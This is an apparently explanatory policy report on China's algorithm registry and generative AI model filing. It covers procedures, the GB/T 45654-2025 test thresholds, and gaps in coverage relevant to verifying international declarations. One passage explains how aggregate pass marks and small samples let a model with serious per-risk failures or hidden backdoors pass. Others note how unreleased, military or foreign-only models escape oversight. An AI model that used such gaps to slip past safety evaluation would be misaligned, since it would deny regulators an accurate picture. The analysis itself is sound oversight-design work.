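# China's algorithm registry and model filing system as a basis for international declarations

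## What are China's algorithm registry and model filing system?

China's algorithm registry and its model filing system are two procedures through which companies report to the government on the algorithms and generative AI services they offer to people in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs both. The registry dates from 2022 and holds entries on recommendation feeds, search rankings, chatbots, image generators and delivery-dispatch software. Model filing, which developed from 2023 rules, is more demanding and applies only to companies that offer the public a generative model they have built or adapted.

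The CAC is above all a regulator of online content. DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), a translation with commentary from a Stanford University project, dates the agency's rise to a crackdown on social media in 2013. This background explains much of the information required in the filings.

The Chinese word for filing is *beian* (备案), roughly "putting on record". *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), which compares the Chinese and British registers, points out that the practice is much older than any rule on algorithms. Websites in mainland China need a filing number, and the CAC's own site shows one at the foot of its pages. In principle, a filing is weaker than a licence, because the company notifies the office and the office records it. In AI, filings have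 become more like licences, more so for models than for algorithms.

Companies submit these filings to their own government, whereas a *declaration* is a formal statement of facts that a state gives to other states or to an international body under an agreement. The *verifier* is the foreign government or international body that checks the declaration. A declaration is *correct* if what it states is true, and *complete* if it includes everything the state was obliged to declare. For example, a Chinese declaration listing 1,245 generative AI services would be correct if every service on the list existed and matched its description, and complete if the list included every service that the agreement covered. A verifier can test an entry by examining the service it describes, but has no entry to test for a service that was left out.

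### The rules, 2021 to 2026

The registry began as one line in a policy document that did not bind companies. On 17 September 2021, the CAC and eight other bodies, including the Communist Party's propaganda department and the Ministry of Public Security, issued guiding opinions on the governance of algorithms. They gave themselves about three years to build a system of supervision. The ninth of the fifteen measures in DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021) calls for filing algorithms, grading them and publishing the results.

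Binding rules were already in draft. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces them to the Party's unease about Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm instead of an editor to choose what each reader saw. Other grievances later influenced the rules. A 2020 magazine article described how algorithms dictated food delivery riders' routes and deadlines and put the riders in danger, and the outcry led to clauses on workers' pay and hours. Four agencies signed the final provisions on recommendation algorithms on 31 December 2021, and the provisions took effect on 1 March 2022.

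These provisions created the registry. Article 24, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), requires a provider to report its identity, what its service does and what type of algorithm it uses within ten working days of starting the service. The provider must also submit a self-assessment and a text for publication. Article 2 lists five categories of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select, search and filter, or dispatch and decide. The registry therefore covered generative algorithms from the start, although Sheehan observes that the provisions never use the words "artificial intelligence".

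The CAC published the registry's first thirty entries in August 2022, from Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and other large platforms. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found the public pages so general that an outsider could almost have guessed their contents. The registry's user manual showed that companies had to submit much more information that was not made public.

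A second set of rules, on "deep synthesis", took effect on 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis is a Chinese regulatory term for the use of deep learning and similar techniques to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. Article 19 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) extends filing to the providers of such services and to "technical supporters", the firms that supply technology for others' services. Article 13 requires app stores to check an app's filing and security assessment. The definition of deep synthesis includes question-and-answer dialogue, so chatbot providers had to file before China had any rules specifically on generative AI.

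That rule, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, came into force in August 2023. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, Article 17 requires a security assessment from services that could sway or mobilise the public. The *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies, paraphrases the same duty and adds algorithm filing under the 2022 provisions. Neither account of the text mentions a separate filing for models, but the guide later describes one, with test accounts, technical tests by the provincial office and a second review by the national CAC. Pi and colleagues likewise find no explicit legal basis for the mixture of online forms, consultations and tests that companies go through. Model filing seems to have developed in practice around the security assessment. If so, the CAC can change much of what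 it requires without rewriting the Measures.

The standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out part of this practice in writing. China's standards authorities issued it on 25 April 2025 and it took effect on 1 November 2025, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard builds on a technical document of February 2024, available in English as AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. Under that earlier text, a provider that files must assess itself against the listed requirements and submit the report. The letters GB/T mark the new standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but Pi and colleagues call it the de facto benchmark for model filing, and a company that wants a filing number has little reason to depart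 from it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The standard's drafters chose "security" for their English title and CSET chose "safety", so the same requirement can look like two different ones in English.

The CAC has kept adding duties to this system. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists rules on labelling AI-generated content (September 2025) and on "anthropomorphic" services (July 2026), meaning companion apps that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Providers of companion apps must carry out a security assessment at launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Under ethics review rules in force since March 2026, a company that has already made a filing that included an ethics review can skip a repeat review by outside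 experts. Pi and colleagues describe the registry as scaffolding to which regulators can keep adding requirements. This is among its more promising features as a basis for an international declaration, since the CAC has several times brought in a new class of service without having to create a new institution.

### Who has to file

The duty to file applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力), a phrase the CAC took from its 2018 regulation on security assessments. In DigiChina's translation, Article 2 of that regulation applies the phrase to forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short videos, live streaming, information sharing, mini-apps and similar functions. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or that can incite people to "engage in specific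 activities".

In practice, it hardly matters that a chatbot answering one user at a time is not an obvious fit for either part of the phrase. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, a guide from the law firm Guantao, 王 and 杨 advise companies to read the phrase broadly, because any information service offered to the public may count. Pi and colleagues go further, concluding that filing applies to all public-facing AI services in China, including image generators and programming interfaces open to users, wherever the developer is based. The registry supports their conclusion, since it contains thousands of small companies with a single product each, few of which can have much power to mobilise people.

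Some of that breadth may come from caution, though. On paper, the penalty for not filing is mild. Companies get a warning and an order to correct the problem, and those that refuse, or whose cases are grave, face a suspension of updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. But Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, warn in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the CAC may take unfiled services offline, especially those with many users or illegal content. Because a needless filing takes only some paperwork and a company can lose its business by not filing, a lawyer will usually advise a client to file. Custom has done more than any published definition to settle how far the duty to file extends. That would be awkward for a verifier, because nobody can judge whether a list is complete without knowing exactly what belongs on it.

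The phrase concerns a system's influence over the public, not its capability. It covers a modest chatbot in an app store but not a far stronger model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

### Three procedures

English-language writing often runs the procedures together under the name "registration". There are three of them.

| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it | What the company receives |
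|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | An algorithm behind a public-facing service, or generative technology supplied for one | National or provincial CAC office, online | A filing number for the algorithm |
| Generative AI service filing (model filing) | A company's own or adapted generative model, offered to the public | Provincial office first, then the national CAC | A filing number for the service |
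| Application registration | An application that calls a model already filed | Provincial office | A launch number (上线编号) |

Pi and colleagues describe the Chinese system as pre-market approval. That description fits model filing better than algorithm filing. In model filing, officials test the service and can tell the company to change it. In algorithm filing, Article 24 of the 2022 provisions allows a company to file after its service has started, and Article 25 requires the regulator to issue a number within thirty working days if the papers are complete. Incomplete papers are the only ground for refusal that Article 25 mentions. Algorithm filing has moved somewhat closer to pre-market approval because several app stores now ask for an algorithm's number before they list a new app. Even so, the number is evidence only that the regulator received a full set of documents.

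For example, an imaginary Guangzhou company, Lychee Chat, launches a chatbot app that sends each question to a model already filed by another Chinese company. Lychee needs an application registration from the provincial office. According to the Guangzhou guide, it can leave out the security assessment report required for model filing. It must also display the name and filing number of the model it uses.

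Lychee should expect to file its algorithm as well as its model. Yin and colleagues write that generative products need "dual filing", but in their worked example the generative component goes through model filing alone, and only the search and ranking components go through algorithm filing. The registry figures support the stricter reading, that generative services need both. About two-thirds of the registry's entries in November 2025, some 3,900, concerned generative services, more than five times the number of generative products that had completed model filing at about that time.

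A year later Lychee downloads an open model, trains it further on its own data and switches the app to it. Because Lychee now offers an adapted model, registration is no longer enough and it must go through generative AI service filing. If it adds a feed of suggested conversations, it also files the recommendation algorithm. If it sells access to its model to other businesses, it becomes a technical supporter and files in that role. If Lychee had built its first app on an American model that nobody had filed in China, it could not have used the lighter registration route even then. If it had used its chatbot only inside the office, it would not have had to file anything.

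### How large the system is

Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 algorithm entries from 3,787 companies and other entities in November 2025. They had to compile the figure themselves because the CAC publishes entries in batches of Word documents and offers no searchable database. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* describes an August 2024 batch of 487 entries. The British register, which covers only the government's own tools, had roughly eighty records in 2025.

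Of the 3,787 entities, 76% have a single entry. Tencent has the most with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23, Baidu with 19, SenseTime with 16 and Xiaobing, a former Microsoft research venture, with 14. These five account for less than 2% of the registry in total. The number of entries is a poor guide to a company's technical importance. DeepSeek had two, and the first appeared in June 2024, seven months before the company released the model that made it famous. Subsidies also distort the count. Shenzhen pays up to one million yuan for each registered algorithm, which gives some companies a reason to file unrelated to the law.

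Model filing is smaller and growing fast. More than 700 products had completed filing by December 2025, according to China Daily's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China*. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245 filed services, with another 955 registered applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October alone, companies completed 133 filings and 224 registrations. The filings included three services that run on the user's phone and one companion service under the new anthropomorphic rules. In January and February, companies had completed 48 filings and 46 registrations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. The Chinese new year holiday fell in that period, so the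 jump probably overstates the trend. Registrations also rose from about half of the new cases to nearly two-thirds, which means a larger share of newcomers are building on models that somebody else has filed.

Adding the algorithm entries, filed services and registered applications together would give a meaningless total, because the same model can be counted several times. A company with its own chatbot can appear in the registry for its algorithm and in the model list for its service. A second company that builds on the same model adds a registration and probably its own algorithm entry.

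## What must a company submit, and how do officials check it?

Lychee Chat, the imaginary Guangzhou company, must make separate filings for the algorithm and the model once its chatbot runs on a model it has adapted itself. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the algorithm filing usually comes first and is largely a formality. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The model filing is harder because officials test the model and can send it back several times.

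### The algorithm filing

Lychee files its algorithm through the CAC's online portal in three stages. In the first stage, it identifies itself by submitting the documents that Pi and colleagues list: a business licence, the legal representative's identity document, the identity document and proof of employment of the person responsible for the algorithm, the website's filing record and a signed letter of commitment. It also completes a form about its algorithm security department and its internal policies on monitoring, emergencies and ethics review. According to *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a guide the law firm Zhong Lun wrote soon after the 2023 Interim Measures, an official must manually approve this information before the company can continue.

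In the second stage, the company gives the algorithm's name, category, purpose, data sources, architecture and logic. Sheehan and Du found in the portal's user manual that a company must name every open-source and self-built dataset it used for training and give the source of each. It must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They found no sign that officials obtain the code. Lychee uploads two documents at this stage, a security self-assessment and a text for publication.

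The third stage links the algorithm to a product. Lychee describes where users encounter the algorithm in its app and what the algorithm does there. It also reports its monthly active users, the controls it gives users over personalisation and its protections for young people. A firm that supplies technology to other businesses describes its technical support instead. A firm that both serves users directly and supplies other businesses files twice, as Baidu did for its ERNIE model.

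The self-assessment contains most of the substantive information. The CAC provides seven templates for it, one for each type of algorithm or role. All seven have sections on reducing risks and protecting users' rights. The recommendation feed template also covers the diversity of what users see, the delivery dispatch template covers how the company evaluates the algorithm's decisions, and the chatbot template covers the security of the model and its data. The company writes the whole report, including the conclusion on whether its algorithm is secure.

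The legal limit is thirty working days, but Zhong Lun's lawyers have seen filings take more than two months because officials return papers for correction and the company must resubmit them.

### A model filing from start to finish

To file its model, Lychee first contacts the Guangdong provincial office and obtains a filing form. Companies file where they are located. *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Mok, 2024) summarises a notice that directs providers in Shanghai to the Shanghai office. Some of Bit Wise's sources described companies starting the model filing process themselves, while others said that it always began with a request from the CAC after the algorithm filing.

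Lychee then assesses its own model and assembles the filing documents. The Guangzhou guide lists a security assessment report, a service agreement, a privacy policy, rules for the people who label its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The service agreement, labelling rules, keyword list and test questions have no counterpart in an algorithm filing.

Lychee also creates two kinds of test account for officials, one with its moderation layer and one without. Chatbot companies usually filter both what users type and what the model answers. The unfiltered account lets an official see what the model produces on its own. This matters because the main pass mark in GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard for these services, applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing. A foreign verifier with only the public app would see the filtered service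 and could not repeat that test.

The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model. If either falls short, Lychee revises the papers or the model to address the office's comments and resubmits. Once the office is satisfied, it sends the case to the national CAC, which reviews the papers again and does its own technical evaluation. A company that fails at this level has to file again.

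Practice may be less orderly than the guide suggests. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others said the offices only forwarded documents, so the procedure may vary by province. Lawyers also reported that the CAC had outsourced tests to other agencies, though Bit Wise could not establish which. Yin and colleagues add that officials are more cautious about products that depend on foreign software services or infrastructure, which often lack the content controls that Chinese rules require.

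If the model passes, Lychee receives a filing number and the CAC adds the service to its public list. Lychee must then report any change to the filed information within ten working days. If it closes a recommendation service, it has twenty working days to cancel that service's filing.

Companies seem to report very few changes. In September and October 2026, when the list was approaching 1,245 services, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded a change to one of them. Chinese developers update their models far more often than that. Most likely, an update counts as a change only if it alters something on the published list, such as the name of the service or its provider, but companies may also be failing to report changes that they should. GB/T 45654-2025 requires a company to repeat its own safety assessment after "important" updates but does not define "important". A filing is therefore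 best read as a description of the model on the day officials tested it, and a declaration that accurately copies a two-year-old filing could describe a model that the company no longer runs.

### The tests in GB/T 45654-2025

The standard names 31 risks in five groups. Eight fall under violating "socialist core values", including inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical information and psychological counselling.

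To test for these risks, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130, so the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. The bank must cover every language and medium that the service supports, and the company must update it at least once a month.

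Two more question banks test whether the model refuses the right questions. One holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. The other holds at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. Without this second bank, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

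The company also checks its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, it examines a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", here meaning that it contains one of the first 29 risks, the company may not use the source. It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. It then filters the data and runs the training data tests in the table.

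| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions from the main bank | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Model's answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions from the main bank | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Model refuses no more than 5% |
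| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items for each medium | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data for each medium | At least 98% acceptable |

Suppose Lychee tests its adapted model with the smallest permitted samples. Human markers find a risk in 93 of 1,000 answers, so 90.7% are acceptable. Software flags 88 of another 1,000, so 91.2% are acceptable. Both results pass. The model also refuses 287 of the 300 questions it should refuse (95.7%), which passes because the minimum is 285. But it refuses 17 of the 300 questions it should answer (5.7%), and the limit is 15. Under the standard, a model must meet every requirement for output, so Lychee's model fails. Lychee has to make it less cautious while still passing the other three tests.

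A pass can hide a serious weakness, because each pass mark applies to the total and not to each risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 50 about the promotion of terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all 25, and to no others, would score about 97.5% and pass. In the refusal test, the minimum of 20 questions on a risk, out of 500, would give about 12 in a sample of 300. If the model answered all 12 and refused the rest, its refusal rate would be 96%, which is also a pass. A verifier would learn much more from the results for each risk than from a declared overall rate.

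Because the samples are small, a model can pass by luck. A model that would wrongly refuse 6% of all suitable questions should fail, but in a random sample of 300 it has a little more than a one-in-four chance of staying within the limit. The standard does not prohibit a company from drawing another sample after a bad result.

The larger problem is that the company writes its own test questions. The standard specifies how many there must be and which risks they must cover, but not how hard they must be. Two companies could both report 95% after tests of very different difficulty. Officials can correct for this by asking the model their own questions through the test accounts. No official document describes what they ask, though everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected content control to come first.

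Other parts of the assessment concern paperwork. One example is the check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in a prompt. The assessor looks for a technical plan to detect them and records showing that the company carried it out. A company can meet this requirement and still have missed a backdoor.

The numbers also differ in legal weight. The 90% mark for answers and the 5% limit for data sources are in the main text of the standard. The question banks, the refusal rates and the marks for filtered training data are in an appendix labelled "for reference". CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release models quickly. Developers including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, as did universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

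### What officials receive and what the public sees

Little of this material is published. Pi and colleagues found that the downloadable lists of algorithm filings contain only a few names, the category, the main purpose and the filing number for each entry.

| Subject | What officials receive | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Licence, identity documents, security policies | Company name |
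| Algorithm | Data sources, architecture, logic, self-assessment | Name, category and a short description |
| Product | Monthly users, functions, controls for users and minors | Product name and main purpose |
| Model tests | Assessment report, test questions, blocked keywords, labelling rules, test accounts | Nothing |
| Outcome | Each round of submissions and corrections | A filing number, if the company succeeds |

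The short descriptions add little. For example, Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, filed the algorithm behind its list of trending searches. Sheehan and Du report that, according to the public text, the algorithm adds scores for searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the sum by a coefficient for user interaction. The text omits how Weibo calculates any of these scores and when its staff intervene.

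Britain's register has nearly the opposite design to China's. Pi and colleagues describe a searchable website that lists details of each tool's data, architecture, performance and risks, but no regulator checks the entries or can block a tool because of them.

The public lists are still useful in bulk, as the counts by Pi and colleagues show, and a foreign government could make similar counts today without China's cooperation. It would need an agreement to get the information in the middle column of the table, where the test results and the list of training datasets are probably the most valuable items.

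### Registration or licence?

Two scholars of Chinese AI policy describe the filing process in nearly opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators had in practice turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. The CAC mostly keeps records if Zhang is right, but on Sheehan's account it decides which models the public can use and could one day apply that power to other dangers.

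The text of the law supports Zhang's view. The 2023 Interim Measures rely on the 2022 filing procedure, which let companies file after launch, and nothing in the wording suggests months of testing.

Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's account, at least for model filing. The lawyers described a second procedure that had developed alongside the original, in which officials gained access to a model before launch and could require several rounds of further training. One lawyer said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Much of the disagreement probably arises because there are two procedures with almost the same name. Algorithm filing still resembles the registration that Zhang described. The Guangzhou guide now puts in writing what the lawyers reported about model filing. Models are tested at two levels, and only those that pass both receive a number.

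However, model filing lacks some features expected of a licence. The Guangzhou guide gives no deadline for either review. According to one of the lawyers, a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. Some companies may keep doing this for a long time without ever receiving a refusal they could challenge.

The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate how many applicants fail. In May 2024 the Chinese technology news outlet 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models, of which about 45% had completed filing. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public, so the unfiled models were not all rejections. A verifier who finds a model missing from the list cannot tell whether the company is waiting for a decision, has given up, or never needed to file.

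These interviews are more than two years old, and the lawyers stressed how quickly the procedure was changing. One said that the CAC was considering limiting the full procedure to high-risk models because it was struggling with the number of filings. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline model filing and reduce its cost to companies. GB/T 45654-2025 has since given companies and officials a common set of pass marks, which may have made decisions more consistent. Officials still have wide discretion because they choose their own test questions and decide when a model is good enough.

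### What happens to companies that do not file

Because the fines are small, the main threat to a company is losing access to its customers, and app stores do much of the enforcement. Zhong Lun explains that under the deep synthesis rules, a store can refuse to list an app that has not met its filing duties, warn the developer, suspend the service or remove it. Even before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading store announced on 31 July 2023 that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, according to 解 and colleagues. The store told the developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China.

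The CAC has since become more active itself. On 30 April 2026 it announced a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The campaign mostly targeted disinformation and other harmful content, but officials also checked whether large models had been registered as required, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). In June the CAC opened a platform for public complaints about AI, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports.

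By early July, officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to the CAC's own account of the first phase of its campaign, in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Officials also took more than 1,300 AI goods off sale and removed nine open-source datasets. Beijing's office combined checks by the platforms themselves with patrols and technical screening, while Guangdong's visited sites and summoned companies for formal talks. Huawei added a specific check of generative AI filings to its app store.

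The CAC gave no separate figure for missing filings among the 14,000 products. The campaign also covered weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels, so some of those products may well have been filed or registered. Comparing the total with the 2,200 or so services and applications that had completed filing or registration by the end of October would therefore be misleading. But the CAC named failure to file or register first among the problems it was tackling, so officials evidently believe that a fair number of services are missing from their lists. If the regulator is still looking for unfiled services inside China, Beijing could not honestly promise another government that a declaration based on the lists was complete.

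According to Pi and colleagues, extreme cases can lead to criminal punishment. Yin and colleagues describe the prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, a companion app, but that case concerned pornographic content that the AI generated, so it is not evidence that people go to prison for failing to file.

### How much officials can verify

Doubts about the CAC's expertise go back to the registry's first year. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials at a meeting. That anecdote is old, and the CAC does not have to rely on its own staff. The national computer emergency response centre and several state laboratories helped draft GB/T 45654-2025, so the government has technical institutions to call on. In 2026, Pi and colleagues still could not establish how officials verify technical submissions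 or whether they have the capacity to do so.

Officials' workload is rising. The CAC completed 446 model filings in 2025, about 37 a month, and local offices added 330 application registrations, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In the first ten months of 2026, the monthly averages rose to about 50 filings and 52 registrations. The work is also unevenly distributed. Beijing accounted for 30% of filed models in January, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), so its office handles many more cases than most.

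Testing what models produce should still be affordable. If officials repeated all the human-marked tests of answers for every filing, they would mark answers to 1,000 questions from the main bank and 300 from each of the two refusal banks. At 50 filings a month, that is 80,000 answers, which eight people could mark in twenty working days if each marked 500 a day. Repeat submissions might double or triple the work, and images and video take longer to judge than text, but a national regulator could find the staff.

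Training data is much harder to check. To repeat the human test, an official would have to draw 4,000 items at random from data on the company's servers, which a test account can't access. The materials in the Guangzhou guide include information about the data but not the data itself. Neither the guide nor Bit Wise's account of the interviews mentions inspectors taking such samples during a filing. Unless inspectors do this without publicity, officials are relying on the company's records for where the data came from, how much of it was acceptable and how the company labelled it. A declaration based on these filings could therefore use the government's own tests to support statements about a model's answers, but it would rely mostly on the company's word for statements about training.

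## Which systems and dangers do the filings leave out?

The filing duty applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a system that never reaches that public appears on neither of the CAC's lists, however powerful it is. An international agreement would probably focus most on *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Chinese companies build models close to that level. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites independent assessments from mid-2026 that put leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones.

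### Research and internal use

Article 2 of the Interim Measures limits the rules to services that provide generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public.

The CAC made this exemption explicit after a public consultation. In *平衡与发展*, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, compare the final text with the April 2023 draft. They write that the change greatly reduces the burden on developers still working on a model and reassures companies that use generative AI only to help their own staff. The exemption makes sense for a regulator of online content, since the public doesn't receive content from a model that nobody outside the company can use.

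A developer could use a frontier model to write code, run experiments or help train a successor without ever filing, because Article 2 sets no time limit on this exemption and no level of capability above which it ends.

Chinese officials learn of some unreleased models through channels other than model filings. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of reports for the Asia Society on the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, cites press accounts from July 2026. According to these accounts, the authorities had met large technology companies to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most capable models, including some that the companies had not yet released.

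Most developers will probably not wait long to file, because they compete fiercely and need customers. But the company decides when to file, and the field is moving so quickly that a model held back for six months could be well ahead of any model on the CAC's list.

### Military and state systems

Article 2 does not mention the armed forces, but the rules apply only to services for the public. They therefore exclude models that help an army analyse intelligence or plan a cyberattack, as well as companies' internal chatbots and models that a ministry or police force provides only to its own staff. This exclusion would not apply to a chatbot on a city government's public website, and Article 2 has no general exemption for state providers.

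The military could use a frontier model permanently without filing it. An army unit could even take a commercial model that has already completed filing and train it further on classified data, and the CAC's list would show only the commercial service. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, but state ownership doesn't affect its duty to file, which depends on what it offers the public.

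Negotiators might decide to exclude military systems from an agreement, in which case a Chinese declaration could omit them and still be complete. But this would create a large exception to any limit on training, since a state could claim that a prohibited training run was military.

### Products offered only abroad

A Chinese company that sells access to its model only to foreign customers does not need to make a model filing. Such a business is commercially plausible, since Graylin and colleagues found that text assistants earn little in China and that foreign demand has become the main source of growth for Chinese AI developers.

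An established developer usually has users in China too, so its main models will normally appear on the CAC's list. But a start-up or subsidiary that serves only foreign markets might never file, even for a frontier model. A verifier could still find the product, because its customers would be in other countries, but would learn much less about how the company had trained the model.

Export controls may eventually give the Chinese government separate records of some of these models. The contents page of *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, lists an October 2026 issue on new Chinese AI export controls. According to the issue's headline, the controls do not mean the end of open models.

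### Open weights

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download and run it. The Interim Measures regulate services that provide generated content to the public, and posting weights online is not obviously such a service. If another company uses the weights to build a chatbot for Chinese users, that company has to file.

The deep synthesis rules also require technical supporters to file, and Han Kun (2023) reads that duty as covering companies that supply an underlying model. It is unclear whether the duty applies to a developer that uploads weights and has no dealings with the people who download them.

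A frontier model could therefore spread around the world before its developer had filed anything. The gap is probably small for China's best-known developers, because they also run chatbots or sell access to their models in China. It is wider for university laboratories and start-ups with no product. Their models may still reach the list indirectly. When the imaginary Lychee Chat adapts an open model and files it, the list shows the service under Lychee's name. A dozen companies could file adapted versions of a model whose original developer had never filed.

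Discovering a danger late also matters more for open-weight models, because officials can order a chatbot offline but cannot recall every copy of a model's weights. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a guidance document from the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, acknowledges that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that developers have no way to repair every copy.

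### Why filing comes too late to limit training

Suppose an agreement prohibited any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, also called the model's *training compute*. A company with 50,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would do 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in total and reach the limit after five million seconds, or about 58 days.

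The company stops there, just over the limit. It spends two months testing the model and using it internally, then three months going through model filing. The CAC adds the service to its list about seven months after training began and five months after the company broke the agreement. By then, the company may have used the model to develop the next one, and copies may have leaked. A verifier that relied on the list could respond to the breach only after it had happened.

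Algorithm filing comes even later, since companies can file up to ten working days after launch. Model filing gives officials a chance to stop a public release, so it would suit an agreement in which states promised to test dangerous models before releasing them. A limit on training, however, requires a report before the run starts or, at the latest, while it is under way.

An earlier deadline would not be enough, because the filings describe services. Han Kun points out that companies file services under both the recommendation rules and the deep synthesis rules. The Guangzhou guide's list of documents does not include a log of training runs, an inventory of chips or a list of data centres. Even if the filing form asks about computing resources in general terms, the answer covers only one service at one moment.

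Filings do not correspond one to one with training runs. A company can make several filings for a chatbot, a phone assistant and a business tool all built from a single run, while an abandoned run produces no filing. A verifier could not work out, even roughly, how many large training runs had taken place in China from a count of 1,245 filed services.

Some of the missing information is public, but only because a company chose to publish it. Prabhakar and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million processor-hours on Nvidia H800 chips to train its V3 model. A verifier could estimate training compute from such a figure, but the filing rules don't require DeepSeek's competitors to publish one.

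Much of the hardware used to train Chinese frontier models is outside China. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers still train these models largely on chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, accessed through partners in other countries. People at the conference described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind. Even a perfect inventory of data centres in China would therefore miss many of the most important training runs, unless Chinese companies had to report what they did abroad or the host countries made their own declarations.

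### Which dangers the tests cover

The 31 risks in GB/T 45654-2025, the standard for model filing, mostly follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures. That article bans certain content and sets duties on discrimination, commercial conduct and other people's rights.

The 31 risks do not include the dangers that would most concern an international agreement, including help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and *loss of control*, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Official guidance does name these dangers, as the table shows.

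| Danger | Tests for model filing | AI Safety Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Banned political content and discrimination | Required, with a minimum number of questions for each risk | Named |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | No category; some questions might fall under terrorism or national security | Named in versions 1.0 and 2.0 |
| Cyberattack | No category for attacks that a model carries out or assists | Named, with its own subsection in version 3.0 |
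| Loss of human control | Absent | Named, with its own principle since version 2.0 |

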